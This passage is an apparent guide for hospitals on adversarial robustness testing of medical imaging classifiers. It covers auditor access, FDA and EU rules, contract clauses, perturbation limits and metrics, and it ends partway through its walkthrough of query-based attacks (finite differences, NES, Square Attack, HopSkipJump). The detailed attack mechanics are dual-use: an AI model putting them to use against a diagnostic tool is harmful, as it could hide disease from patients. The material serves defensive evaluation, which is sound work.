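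Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also isn't a reason to deny a hospital gradients, because a vendor can provide those through an interface without showing anyone the code.

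*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, makes a better case for queries. Auditors can choose new inputs instead of relying on past records, and they can run the same test on products with different internal designs, which would help a hospital compare two retinopathy tools before buying. Query access also carries less risk than stronger forms of access, though the paper doesn't settle when auditors need those stronger forms.

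Testers who want to know the worst case for small pixel changes probably need more than query access. Gradients point towards damaging changes that a query attack may never find. A hospital that can get both kinds of access should run the white-box test first and then submit the successful images to its own installation, where the resizing or the quality check may still stop them.

A hospital that can only send queries should describe its result in those terms, such as "no referral was lost in 1,000 queries per photograph," because others can't interpret "passed a robustness audit." For this reason, Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose its access and methods. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

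### Secrecy and the buyer

Some vendors will refuse even the small requests, and they can cite Bortsova and colleagues, who recommend that developers avoid disclosing design specifications and avoid building systems only from standard components such as pretrained architectures and public datasets. An attacker who can't imitate the model has to work with a worse surrogate.

Security engineers have long been wary of relying on the secrecy of a system's design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Like the weights, a backbone is a poor secret because the vendor can't easily replace it after a leak.

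The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bortsova and colleagues recommend secrecy in addition to defences against attack, so they don't treat it as sufficient. Secrecy hinders an attacker, but probably not for long. Former engineers know the design, and an attacker who can query the tool can build surrogates from several common backbones and see which one's attacks work best. The attacker may not need to train them, since Bortsova and colleagues have published all the models from their experiments.

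Keeping the design from the buyer is harder to defend. An evaluator who guesses the wrong backbone may produce weak attacks and mislead the hospital by reporting that the vendor's tool is more robust than it is. Bortsova and colleagues want evaluators to simulate various differences between surrogate and target, but an evaluator who doesn't know the target can't tell how different the surrogates are.

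A confidentiality agreement would resolve most of this. The vendor tells the evaluator the details, and the evaluator leaves them out of any published report. The evaluator can then run the transfer test twice, once with the confidential details and once with only what an outsider could know. If sensitivity under attack is 40% with the details and 75% without them, secrecy is currently preventing a good deal of damage, and the hospital knows roughly what a leak would cost. (These figures are invented.)

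### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants much of the information that the hospital is asking for. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), proposes that manufacturers seeking permission to sell a device describe the architecture, the preprocessing and how they chose any thresholds. If they used a pretrained model, they should explain how they obtained the model and name the dataset it was trained on. The description should be detailed enough for a competent practitioner to produce an equivalent model. The hospital could use it to build a nearly ideal surrogate, but manufacturers would submit it to FDA, not to the hospital.

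The draft also covers evasion, the regulators' term for attacks with adversarial examples. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft's cybersecurity section lists "model evasion" among the AI risks that manufacturers should address for "cyber devices". The National Law Review gives the example of crafting inputs to deceive a model.

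None of this is binding yet. FDA marks the document "not for implementation" and put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its list of planned guidance. In October 2026, the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft.

FDA's current final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), is also non-binding, but it helps manufacturers comply with Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. That section requires them to submit cybersecurity information for cyber devices, broadly those whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A retinopathy tool that sends photographs to a vendor's server would probably qualify.

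FDA recommends that manufacturers test how a device handles misuse and malformed or unexpected inputs, and that they commission penetration tests, in which testers try to find and exploit security weaknesses. FDA's section on testing doesn't mention evasion. A manufacturer could follow it by showing that corrupted image files don't crash the software, without checking whether small changes to a valid photograph cause a wrong diagnosis.

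The reports from these tests go to FDA. For users, FDA recommends more practical information, such as which network ports the device uses and how to set up a firewall. It also says that users need information about potential risks, and that undisclosed vulnerabilities may be relevant to whether a device is safe. A hospital can quote this when it asks for evasion results, but it can't demand them on that basis.

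The guidance is still a useful model for a contract. FDA wants a penetration test report to include the testers' expertise and independence and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If a third party did the testing, the manufacturer should supply the original report and explain any finding it decided not to fix. For the threat model behind such a test, Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI CR515:2025, a document on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

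### What the EU will require, and when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation limit or pass mark, so two vendors could both claim to comply after very different tests.

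Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system, so the hospital should see some of the results. The full test reports are part of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities, and the hospital has no general right to read them.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The previous deadline for devices was 2 August 2027.

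DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates key implications for medtech* notes that most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk. Under the political agreement, they would remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulations, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. That could still change before 2028, because a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025, described in Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, would make the device regulations the primary framework. The Act as adopted exempts many systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so a tool that a hospital buys now may stay outside Article 15 even after the deadline.

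### What to put in the contract

In late 2026, a hospital that wants evasion test results has to negotiate for them, preferably before it signs the contract. The contract also needs to cover later versions of the tool. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers set out changes to an AI device in advance. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, so the hospital may receive a retrained model that no one has tested against evasion attacks.

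After a model update, the evaluator has to compute new attacks. Resubmitting the old adversarial photographs is a quick check, but they may fail only because they were made for the previous weights. FDA also recommends security testing at regular intervals after release, for example annually, since attack methods improve even when the model stays the same.

A hospital could ask the vendor for the following:

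1. The backbone's exact release, the public training datasets and the preprocessing steps, under a confidentiality agreement.
2. Permission to attack the tool, which a standard licence may forbid, and a test instance with raw scores, no rate limits and a quality filter that the evaluator can switch off.
3. Gradients through a protected interface or, failing that, a white-box test by a laboratory that both sides accept.
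4. The original report of every evasion test, with the attacker's assumed knowledge, ε and its intensity scale, the attacks used, the software version and each photograph's score before and after.
5. Prompt notice of any evasion weakness that the vendor learns about later.
6. Notice before any change to the weights, preprocessing or threshold, a repeat of the white-box test on the new version, and time for the hospital to rerun its own attacks before the update goes live.

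## Choosing the perturbation limit and the measure of harm

A perturbation limit (ε) has to be small enough that the altered image still shows the same disease and, if a person will look at it, still looks unaltered. It also has to be large enough for the attack to expose weaknesses, or the classifier will look more robust than it is. No single limit suits every kind of image, and an evaluator who takes one from a published paper has to convert it first.

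### Converting between scales

Limits are easiest to compare as a share of the whole intensity range:

grey levels = 255 × ε / (highest value − lowest value)

Bortsova and colleagues' limit of 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, equals 2.55 grey levels (255 × 0.02 / 2). On a scale from 0 to 1, the same limit is 0.01. An evaluator who used 0.02 on that scale would allow 5.1 grey levels, twice as many as the researchers allowed.

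Limits given as fractions of 255 can also be ambiguous. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) use limits from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which they call clearly visible. They also normalise their images to between −1 and 1. A change of 2/255 is two grey levels if the attack adds it before normalisation but one if it adds it afterwards, so anyone who reuses these limits should check the order in the code.

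An ordinary 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so a limit of 2.55 allows a change of at most 2. Researchers who feed numbers straight into a network don't have this restriction, and Ghamizi and colleagues tried limits as small as half a grey level. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier of kidney cancer subtypes with an ε of 0.0015, and its AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.429. On a scale from 0 to 1, that ε is about 0.4 of a grey level, so rounding to the nearest level would erase it. The result shows how fragile the network is, but someone who can only replace 8-bit files couldn't reproduce it. The evaluator should therefore save each altered image in the format the tool accepts and reload it before measuring the change and reading the score.

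### Images with more than 256 grey levels

X-rays and CT scans usually have finer gradations than photographs. According to *Practical Window Setting Optimization for Medical Image Deep Learning* (2018), images in the DICOM format use 12 or 16 bits per pixel, which gives 4,096 or 65,536 levels. One per cent of the range is then about 41 or 655 levels, compared with 2.55 in an 8-bit photograph.

Nobody can see all of these levels at once. Under optimal conditions the human eye distinguishes 700 to 900 shades of grey, as Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) note in *WindowNet*, and most medical displays show at most 256. Radiologists get around this by choosing a display window, a narrower range of values that the screen stretches from black to white. A window has a centre (its level) and a width, and a pixel inside it appears as

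shown value = 255 × (pixel − lower edge) / width

where the lower edge is the level minus half the width. Everything below the window appears black and everything above it white.

Suppose a 12-bit chest X-ray is viewed with a window of level 1,250 and width 1,000, which covers stored values from 750 to 1,750. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 1,200 to 1,241, its displayed value rises from 115 to 125. Without the window, it would rise by about 2.6 levels, so windowing makes the change about four times as large on the screen. But a pixel that goes from 2,000 to 2,041 is white before and after, so the radiologist sees no change, although a classifier that reads the full range still receives it. A hospital should therefore judge visibility in every window its readers normally use, and report ε in stored levels and also in display levels for the narrowest window.

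A 12-bit file also allows finer changes, since one 8-bit level spans 16 of its levels. These changes are useless to an attacker if the tool converts images to 8 bits, but they may matter if it doesn't. Wollek and colleagues found that classifiers trained on 12-bit X-rays had a mean AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.759 for 8-bit X-rays, so the finer levels seem to contain information that a network can use. Bortsova and colleagues tested their X-ray models on ChestX-ray14, a public collection whose publishers had already reduced the images to 8 bits, so attacks on those images can't show what someone could do with a 12-bit original.

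*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) converted 16-bit X-rays to 8 bits, using window limits supplied by the hospital, before altering any pixels. This made the alterations comparable across three datasets. But this order would be wrong for simulating an attacker in the image archive, who changes the 16-bit file before the tool converts it. The evaluator should alter the image at the stage where the threat model assumes the attacker has access.

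### How much change a person can see

Bortsova and colleagues tried six limits, from 0.01 to 0.06, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The first authors viewed a sample of original and altered images side by side and judged how subtle the changes looked. For all the test images, they also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch:

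SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here x and y are the original and altered patches, μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance (how much its pixels differ from one another), and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The score is 1 when the patches are identical.

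SSIM penalises noise more in smooth areas than in busy ones. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts 2.55 grey levels at each pixel, without changing the patch's mean or correlating with its pixel values. This adds 6.5 to the patch's variance. With the usual C₂ of 58.5, a smooth patch with a variance of 4 scores 66.5 / 73 = 0.91, while a busy patch with a variance of 400 scores 858.5 / 865 = 0.99.

Bortsova and colleagues could see a perturbation of 0.02 in the X-rays, though it was quite subtle, and found it almost imperceptible in the other two kinds of image. They suggest that colour, homogeneity, contrast and resolution could explain the difference, but they didn't test these separately. They chose 0.02 because it was the highest limit that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, and because attacks transferred substantially better than at 0.01 in most of them.

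The retinal photographs changed most as measured by SSIM, although people noticed the changes in X-rays first. For FGSM at 0.02, Bortsova and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.92 for retinal photographs, 0.95 for X-rays and 0.99 for the lymph node images. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a retinal photograph has a flat black border, where SSIM is sensitive to noise that a viewer may ignore. Because of the mismatch, a hospital can't set one SSIM cut-off for all its images. Bortsova and colleagues also point out that there is no accepted cut-off.

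Bortsova and colleagues think a blinded study with medical experts would be the best way to judge visibility. In their own study, the first authors judged it, knowing that every second image was altered and seeing the original beside it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran a blinded observer study on their microscope images and report detection thresholds of 0.19 for attacks on one network and 0.13 for another. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are 48 and 33 grey levels, many times what Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle. The two studies used different images and attacks, so neither threshold is a safe default for a retinopathy tool.

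A hospital could run a small study of its own to choose the limit. A reader sees 100 pairs of photographs, each an original and an altered version in random order, and picks the altered one. A reader who guessed would get about 50 right, and would get 60 or more only about 3% of the time. The hospital repeats this at several limits and keeps the largest one at which readers do no better than chance. This standard is strict because a grader in a real clinic has no original to compare with.

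Readers should also diagnose the altered images, since an adversarial example must leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. A reader who has already seen the original may simply remember it. The researchers behind *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* avoided this problem when ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams. They blurred each exam by a different amount for each radiologist, so every exam got readings at several severities although each radiologist read it once. A study of adversarial images could vary ε in the same way. (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, have tested human readers on adversarial images.)

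Many researchers choose the perturbation limit by convention. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work did, but lowers the limit to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images so that the changes stay imperceptible and don't alter the true label.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) tested white-box attacks and concluded that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs, because much smaller perturbations were enough. In Bortsova and colleagues' black-box tests, the perturbations became visible before the attacks reached full strength. A hospital should therefore test several limits, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and publish all the results. It should name the limit that decides the outcome before the test begins, so that nobody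 can choose a flattering one afterwards.

### Shuffled noise as a control

Any change to an image may damage it enough to cause errors, even if it wasn't designed to. Bortsova and colleagues separated this effect from that of adversarial design by shuffling the adversarial noise, which keeps the same changes but moves them to different places in the image. Other researchers had used standard random noise as the control, but it isn't guaranteed to be the same size as the adversarial perturbation.

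The table gives the AUC of randomly initialised models, averaged over two architectures. The surrogates had the same training data as the targets.

| Images | AUC, unaltered | ε (−1 to 1 scale) | FGSM | FGSM, shuffled | PGD | PGD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
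| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Lymph node | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Lymph node | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

At 0.02, shuffled noise had almost no effect, so nearly all of the damage came from the attack's design. At 0.06, FGSM lowered the retinal AUC by 0.53 and its shuffled version lowered it by 0.13, about a quarter as much. An evaluator who reported only the AUC of 0.33 under FGSM would attribute to the attack's design some harm that ordinary noise of the same size would also cause. The effect of the shuffled noise at 0.06 also depended on the architecture, with an AUC of 0.80 for one of the two retinal models and 0.66 for the other.

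Shuffling the perturbation breaks up any smooth patches and leaves noise like television static, which resizing tends to average out. If the tool shrinks its images, the shuffled noise may do less harm than an equally large but smoother accidental change, such as uneven lighting. Mirroring the perturbation from left to right is a useful second control because it keeps the texture while still putting most changes in the wrong place.

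Some researchers treat random noise as the attack itself. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) tested three kinds of noise on classifiers of skin images: uniform random noise, noise with a Gaussian mask, and noise confined to an anatomical region outlined by a segmentation program. They call all three black-box adversarial attacks because none uses the model's internals. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%, and the F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, by up to 50%.

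Bortsova and colleagues would have used noise like this as a control. It doesn't exploit the model's weaknesses, so the drops show how the classifiers cope with degraded images, and an attacker who chose each change deliberately could probably do more harm with the same ε. A hospital has good reason to worry about a tool that fails on noisy photographs, because dirty lenses are more common than attackers. But if a vendor says that its product "resisted black-box attacks", the buyer should ask whether those attacks were random noise. (Someone who submitted thousands of random patterns and kept the most damaging one would be running a crude query attack.)

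### Changes that a pixel limit misses

An ε of two grey levels rules out many changes that a person might overlook or accept. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that changing a single pixel produced adversarial versions of nearly every type of medical image tested. A 200-level change to one pixel can be easy to miss in a large image, so a limit for these attacks has to count the altered pixels. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification Under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* inserts artefacts into skin images. Classifiers are known to rely on artefacts such as surgical markings, which a dermatologist would see and disregard.

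Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, go further and redraw the whole X-ray with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt. The attack compresses the X-ray into a compact code, adds noise to the code, removes the noise with the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", and turns the result back into an image. The "t" is a made-up word whose meaning the attack can adjust. After each attempt, the attack uses the classifier's gradient to adjust how the prompt is processed, so that the next image is more likely to cause an error. The image generator and the classifier stay fixed. No ε limits any pixel, but the attack keeps the image closest to the original among those that fool the classifier.

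In a test for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), this lowered the AUC of one classifier from 0.79 to 0.39 and of another from 0.76 to 0.56. PGD lowered them to 0.45 and 0.75. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images. For classifiers that looked for several diseases at once, the figure was only 73.8%. The remaining quarter may no longer show the same disease, and an image that no longer shows the same disease isn't an adversarial example, even if the classifier does badly on it.

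Pal and colleagues also report that their images stayed closer to the originals than those from pixel attacks, with an SSIM of 0.91 against 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM. The difference probably reflects the settings of the pixel attacks more than their method. Bortsova and colleagues' FGSM images of chest X-rays had an SSIM of 0.95 at their chosen limit and at least 0.67 at three times that limit. SSIM values from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the FGSM scores is large enough to suggest that Pal and colleagues compared their method with unusually coarse FGSM images.

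The attack needs the classifier's gradients, and Pal and colleagues leave transfer-based and query-based tests to future work. They also call the clinician's assessment initial and say it should be extended to several radiologists. The study is good evidence that a white-box attacker has options outside the pixel limit, but it doesn't show that an outsider could use them on a commercial tool.

To include such attacks, a hospital has to replace ε with another rule, for example that two of three blinded radiologists must give the altered image the same diagnosis as the original. It also needs a different control, because compressing and redrawing an X-ray might by itself cause classification errors. The evaluator could redraw each image with an ordinary prompt and compare the scores. The results belong on a separate line of the report, since a tool that withstands changes of two grey levels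 may still fail on redrawn images.

### Missed disease and false alarms

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have referable retinopathy. On unaltered photographs, the tool flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 90%. An attacker then alters the photographs of 45 of the 90 patients whose disease was detected, so that the tool no longer flags them. Sensitivity drops to 45%, but accuracy is still 85.5%, because most patients don't have the disease and the attacker didn't alter their photographs. An evaluator who reported only accuracy would make the loss of half the detected cases look minor.

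Suppose a different attacker wants false alarms and gets the tool to flag 270 of the 810. Specificity falls to 60%. The attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that an attack turns into errors, is 50% for hiding disease and 33% for creating false alarms. The pooled rate is 35% (315 of 900), close to the false-alarm rate because that group has nine times as many patients. The two errors also have different consequences. In the scheme proposed for England, a human grader would check every false alarm but only a tenth of the negatives.

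A different weakness of the AUC is that it stays the same when an attack lowers every score by the same amount, because the ranking doesn't change. For example, if two diseased eyes score 2.4 and 2.6 and two healthy ones score 0.9 and 1.2, the AUC is 1. If an attack lowers every score by 0.8, the AUC is still 1, but both diseased eyes are now below a referral threshold of 2, so neither patient is referred.

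The main results should therefore be sensitivity and specificity at the hospital's threshold, each measured under its own attack. Each should be reported with its clean value, its value under control noise, and the number of patients. The AUC is still useful for comparing attacks, or when a hospital hasn't chosen its threshold yet.

### Images with several diseases

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and a classifier may get some right and others wrong. Pal and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier's score for every disease present falls below that disease's threshold. An attack that hid a collapsed lung but left a harmless finding detectable would count as a failure.

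Ghamizi and colleagues propose a measure that gives partial credit. Their k-accuracy compares the k diseases with the highest true labels to the k diseases with the highest predicted scores:

k-accuracy = (number of diseases in both lists) / k

They average this over all images, and call the average k-robust accuracy when the images are adversarial. Suppose an X-ray shows effusion (fluid around the lung), atelectasis and an enlarged heart. After an attack, the classifier gives pneumothorax (air around the lung) 0.9, effusion 0.5, atelectasis 0.4 and enlarged heart 0.1. Two of its top three diseases are correct, so the 3-robust accuracy for this image is 2/3.

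The choice of k can reverse a comparison. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six models with PGD at 1/255. At k = 1, the model trained on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection was the most robust, with 15.4% on average, while a model trained on three collections together had about 3%. At k = 3, the combined model led with 35.6% and the NIH model had about 22%. (The 1-robust accuracy also rose when they allowed larger perturbations, which suggests that the attack wasn't finding the worst cases.)

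The measure works poorly when an image doesn't have exactly k diseases. If an X-ray shows only effusion and k is 3, the software has to fill the other two places in the true list arbitrarily, because every other disease is tied at zero. If three diseases are present and k is 1, it has to choose one of them. The measure also ignores thresholds. Effusion could top the list with a score of 0.05 and count as correct, although the tool would flag nothing.

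Their other measure, RISK, reflects how implausible a mistake is. It starts from how often pairs of diseases appear together in the NIH collection. For each disease, Ghamizi and colleagues derive a list of weights, C, in which a high number means that another disease rarely accompanies it. They take the disease that the model considered most probable before the attack, multiply each score after the attack by the corresponding weight, and add up the results:

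RISK = Σ (score after attack × weight)

In the NIH data, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) often appears with atelectasis and rarely with pneumothorax. Suppose the model originally found infiltration, and the weights are 0 for infiltration, 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.9 for pneumothorax. (These weights and the scores below are invented.)

| Scores after the attack | Infiltration | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax | RISK |
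|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused with a common companion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Confused with a rare companion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Nothing found | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

RISK scores the first two mistakes differently, while ordinary accuracy would treat them alike. But it gives its best value to the last row, where the results no longer include the patient's disease. Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish misses from misinterpretations, and their definition of RISK captures only misinterpretations.

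RISK also equates rarity with harm. Two diseases that seldom occur together may need the same treatment, while a disease that often accompanies another may be the one that needs urgent care. The weights come from one collection with automatically generated labels, so another hospital's patients might produce different weights. Ghamizi and colleagues found that RISK didn't correlate with the existing metrics, and conclude that those metrics overlook this aspect of an error. They may be right, but the lack of correlation doesn't show that RISK measures harm to patients.

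For a tool that reports several diseases, a hospital should start with the sensitivity and specificity for each disease at its own threshold. Radiologists can then name the urgent findings, such as pneumothorax, and the evaluator can run an attack meant to hide each one. The evaluator should also report how many test X-rays show each of these findings, since some may be rare.

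## Testing by queries to the deployed model

A hospital that can submit photographs and read the results can attack its own classifier without the weights. In a query attack, the evaluator submits an altered photograph, uses the result to choose the next alteration, and repeats this until the tool gives a wrong answer or the evaluator reaches the query limit. If the tool returns a score, the evaluator can estimate the gradient used by FGSM and PGD, or ignore gradients and keep any change that lowers the score. If it returns only a label, the evaluator has to search for the points where the label changes.

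### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Let F(x) be the tool's score for photograph x. Brightening one pixel value i by a small amount μ, or darkening it by the same amount, gives approximately

F(x + μeᵢ) ≈ F(x) + μgᵢ + ½μ²hᵢ

F(x − μeᵢ) ≈ F(x) − μgᵢ + ½μ²hᵢ

Here eᵢ selects the pixel value, gᵢ is the gradient the evaluator wants, and hᵢ is the rate at which that gradient changes. Subtracting the second line from the first removes F(x) and the hᵢ term, which leaves the two-sided finite difference:

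gᵢ ≈ [F(x + μeᵢ) − F(x − μeᵢ)] / 2μ

In the four-pixel toy model from the first section, the score is 1.8. Brightening the first pixel from 120 to 121 raises the score to 2.3, and darkening it to 119 lowers the score to 1.3. Half the difference between these two scores is 0.5, which is the pixel's multiplier.

Estimating a full gradient takes eight queries for the toy model and 1,572,864 for a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels. At one query per second, the photograph's gradient would take 18 days, and PGD with ten steps would take six months. Comparing each altered photograph with the original instead would halve the number of queries, but the hᵢ term would no longer cancel.

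*ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, estimates the gradient for a few pixel values at a time and changes those values before moving on to others. It may still need hundreds of thousands of queries, according to *FP-ZOO*, which describes a later attack.

### Changing every pixel at once

The evaluator can save queries by changing all the pixels together in a random pattern. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that looks for the change that would most improve the average score of many noisy copies of the image. A noisy copy is x + σu, where u holds one random number per pixel value, drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The gradient of the average score is

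∇ₓ E[F(x + σu)] = E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ

The right-hand side contains only scores and known random numbers, so the evaluator can estimate it from queries. Submitting each pattern together with its exact opposite makes the estimate steadier:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each of the n patterns requires two queries. The difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, is the slope of the score along that pattern. The formula multiplies each pattern by its slope and averages the results. The table shows this calculation for the toy model, using patterns of +1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

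| Pattern | Slope | Slope × pattern |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 0.6 | 0.6, −0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| +1, +1, +1, −1 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 |
| +1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.0 | 1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 |
| Average | | 0.8, −0.27, 0.13, −0.4 |

The true multipliers are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The estimate gets three of the four sizes wrong but all four signs right, and PGD uses only the signs. The estimate took six queries instead of eight, although other patterns might have needed more. In a real photograph, 25 patterns would get barely more than half the signs right, but over hundreds of thousands of pixel values even a slight majority can move the score in the intended direction. At 50 queries per gradient, a budget of 5,000 queries allows 100 steps of PGD.

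Ilyas and colleagues used NES to attack a classifier of everyday photographs, aiming for a particular wrong label each time. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. It could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 13 grey levels, so an attack limited to two levels should need more queries or succeed less often.

### Random search with squares

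*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use the gradient. The attack first shifts each colour in every one-pixel-wide vertical stripe of the image up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour in it up or down by ε from its original value, and submits the result. If the score moves towards an error, the attack keeps the square. Otherwise, it discards the square and tries another.

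The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a 512 by 512 pixel photograph, they would start at about 114 pixels wide and end at about 7. Large squares make crude improvements quickly, and small ones refine them. The shape matters because many neural networks process an image through small square filters, and a solid square fills more of these than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at random positions instead, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

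With ε again at 0.05, the attack fooled a standard network for classifying everyday photographs (ResNet-50) on every image the network had originally classified correctly. Half of these images took 11 queries or fewer. Any wrong label counted as a success, which makes the task much easier than the one Ilyas and colleagues set.

Square Attack is also useful to an evaluator who has gradients, because some models have gradients that mislead PGD. On one such handwritten-digit classifier, PGD with 100 random restarts left robust accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks from the first section, includes Square Attack.

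If a tool shrinks its photographs by averaging four-by-four-pixel blocks, as in the third section's example, the starting stripes should be four pixels wide and aligned with the blocks so that the averaging doesn't cancel them out.

### When the tool returns only a label

For a tool like IDx-DR, most small changes have no visible effect. The exception is a photograph right at the decision boundary, where the label is about to change. There, a small random change tips the label one way or the other and so gives the evaluator some information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this in a cycle:

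1. Start from a version of the photograph that the tool already gets wrong, for example by blending in random noise until the label changes.
2. Try the midpoint between this version and the original. If the tool still gets it wrong, continue from the midpoint, and otherwise search the other half. Repeat until the image is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Submit many copies with tiny random changes. Average those changes, counting each as +1 if the tool still gets the copy wrong and −1 if it gets it right.
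4. Move the image in the resulting direction, further into the wrong side, and return to step 2.

Step 3 estimates the gradient's direction from labels alone:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵦ) · uᵦ

B is the number of copies, uᵦ a random direction, δ the size of the change, and φ the +1 or −1. Chen and colleagues start with 100 copies per cycle and use more in later cycles, when the estimate has to be more precise.

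With each cycle, the altered image gets closer to the original while the tool still misclassifies it. The table shows the largest change to any pixel value, converted to grey levels, as a median over 100 everyday photographs. Boundary Attack is an older method that takes random steps and discards those that restore the correct label.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
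| 1,000 | 66.8 | 14.5 |
| 5,000 | 59.7 | 4.3 |
| 20,000 | 7.7 | 1.8 |

If the perturbation limit ε were two grey levels, an evaluator who stopped HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries would record most of these images as robust. At 20,000 queries, the attack makes the network misclassify more than half of them. It was still improving at 25,000 queries, where Chen and colleagues stopped.

The retinopathy tool IDx-DR may reject a noisy photograph as "not analysable", so an evaluator trying to hide disease may have to start the attack from a photograph of a healthy eye instead. Chen and colleagues warn that starting from an arbitrary image of the desired class can trap the attack in a poor solution, so it is worth trying several healthy eyes. A rejection shouldn't count as hiding the disease if the hospital sends rejected photographs to a human grader.

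The file format is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues set δ, the size of the random changes, to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. For a photograph with 786,432 values at a distance of 10 grey levels, δ is about a hundred-thousandth of a level. Saving the copies as 8-bit files would erase changes that small, so the tool would give every copy the same label. The evaluator has to either use changes of at least one grey level, which makes the estimate rougher, or get a test instance that accepts unrounded values.

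### Matching the attack to the output

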